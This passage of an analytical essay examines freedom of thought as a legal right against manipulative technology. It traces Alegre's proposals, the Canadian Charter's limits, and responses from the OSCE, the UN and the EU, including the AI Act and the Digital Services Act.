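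An example from McCarthy-Jones shows how broadly the right might apply. He notes that the candidate listed first on a ballot paper gains a small advantage, partly because people tend to prefer the first item on a list, and concludes that alphabetical ballots arguably violate voters' freedom of thought. Some US states rotate the names to deal with this, which seems sensible. But if an alphabetical list can violate an absolute right, it is hard to see why the arrangement of a supermarket shelf or a newspaper front page could not.

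O'Callaghan and colleagues also ask whether the reaction to new technology has some features of a moral panic, or alarm far out of proportion to the danger. They compare it with the fear in the 1950s that gory comics turned children into delinquents. Their strongest evidence shows that commentators have exaggerated small laboratory studies of brain scanning. The warning is less convincing for feeds, because the experiments on X found real effects on ordinary users.

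Alegre and Shull reply that not every influence violates the right, since freedom of thought itself depends on free expression and access to information. To separate lawful influence from manipulation, they would have courts look at:

- how widely someone uses a practice, and how intensely and for how long it affects people
- whether people know about it and can understand its effects
- whether its designers meant it to bypass reason or target particular weaknesses
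- whether there is an imbalance of power, and whether people can in practice say no

These factors would probably protect the slaughterhouse campaign, which is open about its purpose and leaves shoppers free to walk away. They would count heavily against the gambling app. The engagement-ranked feed would remain a hard case because it is enormous in scale and few users understand it, but its designers may not have targeted anyone's weaknesses.

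The reply moves the difficulty into the definition. Most of the factors are matters of degree, so a judge would have to weigh them against one another before deciding whether there was any interference. Alegre and Shull's treatment of harm doesn't help, because they reason that manipulation is harmful by definition, as the violation of an absolute right. A judge can't use that kind of harm as evidence that manipulation has occurred.

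Even so, the right would have some effect, because a good purpose would not be a defence. Under Alegre and Shull's test, a health ministry that secretly timed its vaccination messages to people's low moods could not defend itself by pointing to the lives it had saved. It could still argue that the messages were too mild or too easy to ignore to count as manipulation, and the list of factors includes no threshold for mildness.

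## What the brief asks for and how policy bodies responded

Alegre wants legislators to act because courts haven't settled where interference with thought begins. In the brief, she asks states to regulate companies, and asks technologists and lawmakers for incentives to innovate in a way that "supports our inner freedoms". These requests are very general, and in her key points she doesn't specify which practices to prohibit, which regulator should enforce the rules or what the incentives should be.

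Her research for the Digital Freedom Fund had the same goal. *Digital practices that violate freedom of thought and opinion* (Vink, 2021) reports that she was looking for a test case that would push governments to regulate. Her longer 2021 article, addressed to the European Union, contains more detailed proposals for legislators.

### Bans in every sector

In that article, Alegre argued that some of the law she wanted already existed. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest in doing so, unless the person's fundamental rights override that interest. Alegre reasoned that processing which interferes with freedom of thought must always fail this test, because no business interest can outweigh an absolute right. But she admitted that the GDPR doesn't explicitly prohibit personality profiling or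 software that infers emotions. A company can also avoid the test by relying on another legal ground, such as consent.

Alegre therefore wanted lawmakers to define practices that are never permissible, whoever uses them and for whatever purpose. For example, if a camera that reads emotions is unlawful in a police station, it would also be unlawful in a shoe shop. Her template was a proposal from Germany's Data Ethics Commission for five levels of regulation, from no rules for harmless AI systems to a complete ban on the most dangerous. She would put any system that interferes with freedom of thought in the top level.

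This is consistent with treating the right as absolute, since no country permits torture in some industries and forbids it in others. But it makes the definition of interference very important, because a broad ban on inferring people's moods would also prohibit call-centre software that detects a caller's anger and transfers him to a human. Alegre recognised that policymakers would have to clarify what counts as thought, when a thought becomes expression, and where persuasion turns into manipulation. They need to do this before they can draft the bans.

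Bans could also supply some of the incentives the brief mentions. If companies could no longer target advertisements at people's moods, they would have more reason to improve advertisements that match the page, such as one for hiking boots beside an article about hiking. Alegre hoped that Europe would lead the market away from "surveillance capitalism", the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's name for businesses that use personal data to predict and shape behaviour. She answered the complaint that regulation stifles innovation by arguing that innovation depends on people who are free to think. Her main support was a speech by Tim Cook, then chief executive of Apple. Apple makes most of its money from devices, so it has less to lose from limits on targeted advertising than its rivals do.

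### Acting before the harm is certain

Alegre also wanted the EU to apply the precautionary principle, which it already uses in environmental law, to technology that affects the mind. She relied on a definition by UNESCO and its advisory commission on the ethics of science. It calls for action against a harm that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain" if the harm would be morally unacceptable, meaning that it:

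- threatens human life or health
- is serious and effectively irreversible
- is unfair to present or future generations
- falls on people whose human rights nobody has adequately considered

Suppose a company plans a feature for a video app popular with teenagers. The software will infer from a girl's scrolling that she is feeling low, and will send her a notification then because she is likely to watch for longer in that mood. A regulator would first ask whether there are scientific grounds to expect harm. Research on social media and teenage mental health might make the risk plausible, even though nobody had tested this feature. Since the threatened harm is to health, it would count as morally unacceptable.

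The regulator would then have to choose a proportionate response. It might let the company launch the app without the feature, permit a small trial with adult volunteers, and set a date to review the results. It would consult teenagers, parents and developers. It would also consider the downsides of intervening, since the same software might help a depressed girl find support. Without such a rule, the company could launch the feature, and her family might have to prove afterwards that it had harmed her.

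The precautionary principle fits awkwardly with an absolute right. It requires the regulator to weigh the consequences of acting against those of doing nothing, while Alegre values freedom of thought mainly because it allows no weighing. The two could work together if the law banned practices that clearly interfere with thought and applied the precautionary principle to practices that might. Alegre doesn't make this distinction, but it would let her support early action against the notification feature without first establishing that the feature violates anyone's rights.

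In the 2021 article, Alegre applied the principle to technology with "the capacity to interfere" with freedom of thought, which could include television and the printing press. Her 2022 brief referred to technology "designed to interfere" with it. This test is more workable because a regulator can demand a company's design documents, but it could miss a feed that causes unintended harm. She also suggested giving the principle legal force and creating an interdisciplinary body to oversee technology that could interfere with people's minds.

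### Why Canada's Charter doesn't bind companies

All this depends on legislators who are willing to act. Laidlaw, the Calgary law professor who called these freedoms "empty" in Canada, explains why Canadians can't force their legislators to act. Suppose a student in Toronto believes that TikTok has manipulated her thinking. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects freedom of thought, but she can't rely on it against TikTok, because private companies owe their users no constitutional duties. She also can't sue the government for failing to regulate TikTok, because the Supreme Court has warned judges against reviewing "legislative silence".

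Her best chance might be a claim under judge-made law, such as one for intrusion on her privacy. The court would have to develop that law consistently with Charter values, but only in small steps, and Canadian judges have rarely mentioned freedom of thought. However, statutes govern most of what technology companies do, and judges can generally consider Charter values when interpreting a statute only if its wording is ambiguous. Privacy statutes are an exception.

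The Charter is also weaker than the Covenant because it allows reasonable limits on every right it contains. Freedom of thought therefore isn't formally absolute in Canada, even against the government, though Laidlaw thinks it might be treated as absolute in practice.

Laidlaw's objection concerns what Canadian courts can do, not Alegre's reading of international law. She agrees that the Covenant obliges Canada to protect people from companies, and argues that Canadian law may breach it. She wants federal, provincial and territorial governments to impose specific duties on technology companies through privacy, AI and online safety laws. Until then, she recommends training for judges and codes of practice for companies. Her analysis supports Alegre's emphasis on legislation, but also shows that a treaty duty may achieve little if no domestic court will enforce it.

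### Who took up the idea in 2021?

Others were already discussing the idea when the brief came out in May 2021. In December 2020, Jones had named Alegre among the lawyers working on these rights and asked for clear statements from UN expert bodies and endorsements from groups such as the G7.

On 2 March 2021, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child issued General Comment 25, on children's rights in the digital environment. Alegre's 2022 brief reproduces the relevant paragraphs. The committee encouraged states to specify and ban practices that "manipulate or interfere with" children's freedom of thought, and gave emotional analytics as an example. It also said states should make sure nobody penalises children for their religion or beliefs.

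This is close to what Alegre wanted, although "encourages" is weaker than the legal duty she describes and the comment covers only children. The comment came out two months before the brief, so the brief can't have influenced it. In her interview with The Freethinker, Alegre said she believed it was the first example of the right in "international jurisprudence". That seems too strong, because General Comment 22 had dealt with freedom of thought in 1993. The 2021 comment was new in applying the right to profiling and algorithms.

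The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) came closest to Alegre's wording. On 7 July 2021, its media freedom representative and the campaign group Access Now held a workshop on advertising that tracks and profiles people. The concept note for the OSCE's *Expert workshop on surveillance business model* (2021) lists Alegre's three elements in almost the same words as the brief, and the agenda has a session on each. The note also describes a positive obligation on states to protect the right from private actors "by creating an adequate regulatory framework", which closely resembles the brief's third key point.

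The concept note doesn't cite the brief or any other work by Alegre for these passages. The agenda names only the two people who opened the meeting, so it doesn't show whether she took part. Participants shared her website as a resource, so someone involved evidently knew her work. But the matching wording doesn't prove that the organisers used the brief, because the three elements also appear in her longer article from earlier that year. The OSCE's website also has notes for a talk Alegre gave that December, *A Holistic View of Freedom of Opinion and Expression*. The notes show that the OSCE was in contact with her by the end of the year, but not where the July wording came from.

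The participants' notes are more useful as a record of what experts disagreed about. One wanted to ban all manipulation of users, while another asked whether influence that people can resist is really manipulation. A third asked whether a Google search already counts as a private thought. The notes also include suggestions that would make the brief's call for new incentives more concrete, such as advertising that respects privacy, a legal duty of loyalty from platforms to their users, and publicly funded platforms that wouldn't depend on surveillance for revenue.

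In October 2021, Shaheed delivered his UN report on freedom of thought. Three of the four attributes he discussed correspond to Alegre's elements, and the fourth was the "enabling environment" for thinking. He cited Alegre twice, but never the May brief. One footnote cites her submission to his inquiry. The other cites her longer article as the source for the Spanish ombudsman's warning that parties could use data to manipulate political opinions. Shaheed added that Spain's Constitutional Court had implicitly agreed with the ombudsman. That goes further than the judgment, which struck down the law mainly because it was vague.

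His recommendations were more cautious than Alegre's. He encouraged states to review their laws and adopt safeguards against technology that could violate the right. He said companies should examine whether their products might violate it, choose alternatives that comply better with human rights, publish regular reports and allow independent research. He didn't propose her bans in every sector, and he reported experts' warnings that hasty legislation against all forms of thought alteration could obstruct legitimate persuasion and medical innovation. But he recommended a new general comment, which became one of Alegre's main demands.

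### A general comment or a treaty?

In her 2022 brief, Alegre proposed that the UN Secretary-General appoint a special envoy for the protection of the *forum internum*. The UN already had an envoy on technology, but she thought this encouraged officials to respond to each new invention before deciding what people needed protection from. Special rapporteurs such as Shaheed could analyse the problem, but as unpaid, independent experts they had limited power to change institutions. As a precedent, she cited John Ruggie's appointment as special representative on business and human rights, which led to the UN's Guiding Principles on the subject.

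She also asked the Human Rights Committee for a general comment that would define the scope of the right and identify what states must never permit. Her most ambitious suggestion was a new convention that would set out states' practical obligations under the existing right, as earlier treaties had done for the bans on torture and slavery.

A convention could dilute the right, as she feared neurorights would, because governments that use surveillance or propaganda would help write it. A general comment seems better because independent experts would write it, but it would carry less legal force than a convention. The committee has also usually avoided ruling on freedom of thought when individuals have raised it.

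Alegre then helped lead a CIGI programme called *Legitimate Influence or Unlawful Manipulation?*, which began publishing in January 2024. In its first policy brief, Mavinkurve and Lévesque acknowledged that there was still no consensus on where legitimate influence ends and unlawful manipulation begins. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada supported some of the work, including by funding a policy brief that CIGI commissioned from Laidlaw. The views in that brief are Laidlaw's own. The Office's *Hacking the Human Mind* describes the brief and a panel with Alegre.

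In their 2024 report for the programme, Alegre and Shull repeated the call for a general comment. They wanted it to include a test for distinguishing influence from manipulation and examples of technology that violates the right. They preferred the Human Rights Committee as its author because the Committee is independent of political pressure, unlike the Human Rights Council, which consists of governments. They noted that a draft report by the Council's Advisory Committee on technology that reads or alters brain activity had also called for an updated general comment.

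Alegre and Shull acknowledged the obstacles. Many of the largest technology companies depend on targeted advertising, and some armed forces now treat people's minds as military targets. People who don't know they are being manipulated are also unlikely to demand that politicians protect them. In a September commentary, Alegre (2024) again urged the UN to put freedom of thought first when regulating technology. The programme had moved on to generative AI by February 2025, when CIGI's *Generative AI, Democracy and Human Rights* (2025) warned of more sophisticated and personalised election disinformation.

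In 2025, the OSCE's human rights office, ODIHR, returned to the subject with a policy brief on freedom of thought and AI. It called for thorough assessments and strong safeguards before anyone develops, deploys or uses technology that threatens the right. Alegre's precautionary principle would lead to much the same policy, but regulators in many fields require companies to assess risks in advance, so the similarity is weak evidence that she influenced it.

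### What EU law now forbids

The EU has since banned several of the practices that worried Alegre, though usually more narrowly than she wanted. Article 5 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and began to apply in February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. But the ban applies only if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

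The gambling app that times its free bet to a man's low mood might escape both bans. The Act's list of vulnerabilities does not include a passing low mood. The general ban on manipulation might still apply, but a regulator would have to show that the offer was likely to cause significant harm, perhaps through losses that build up over months. Under Alegre's approach, the regulator would not need to prove harm.

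At the OSCE workshop, one participant complained that the EU's definition of manipulation, apparently the one in the Commission's draft AI Act, set "a very high threshold" because it required harm and therefore intent. The final Act covers systems whose purpose or effect is to distort behaviour, but it keeps the harm threshold. That threshold makes it easier to defend the ban against the charge that it outlaws ordinary advertising, but it also leaves many of the practices Alegre objects to outside the ban.

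Other parts of Article 5 have no such threshold. The Act prohibits most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It also prohibits predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, and sorting people by their biometric data to infer their politics or sexual orientation. These rules come close to Alegre's demands on policing and face-reading software. But a shop may use emotion recognition on its customers, subject to other laws, and the biometric ban doesn't stop a social network from inferring users' politics from their "likes".

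The Digital Services Act of 2022 restricts what the network can do with that inference. It bans online platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people with sensitive data, including political opinions, and from showing children any advertisements based on profiling. The first ban would probably prevent the network from showing a job advertisement only to people it had labelled progressive. Since October 2025, a separate regulation has restricted the targeting of political advertisements, the practice that first drew Alegre to the subject.

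The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and the largest must offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Users can avoid a personalised feed if they know about the option and choose it, but platforms can keep personalisation as the default. The Act also bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. This ban doesn't cover practices that already fall under the GDPR or EU consumer law, or services such as the gambling app, which isn't a platform for users' content.

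The Act even includes some precaution. The largest platforms must assess risks to fundamental rights and mental well-being every year, and also before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must then take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce those risks. If the teenagers' video app were large enough, its owner would probably have to assess the mood-timed notification before launching it. The company would do the first assessment itself, and a smaller competitor would have no such duty.

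The European Commission's 2026 work programme included a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, intended to address manipulative and addictive design across consumer services. Such a law could cover the gambling app without a court having to decide what counts as a thought.
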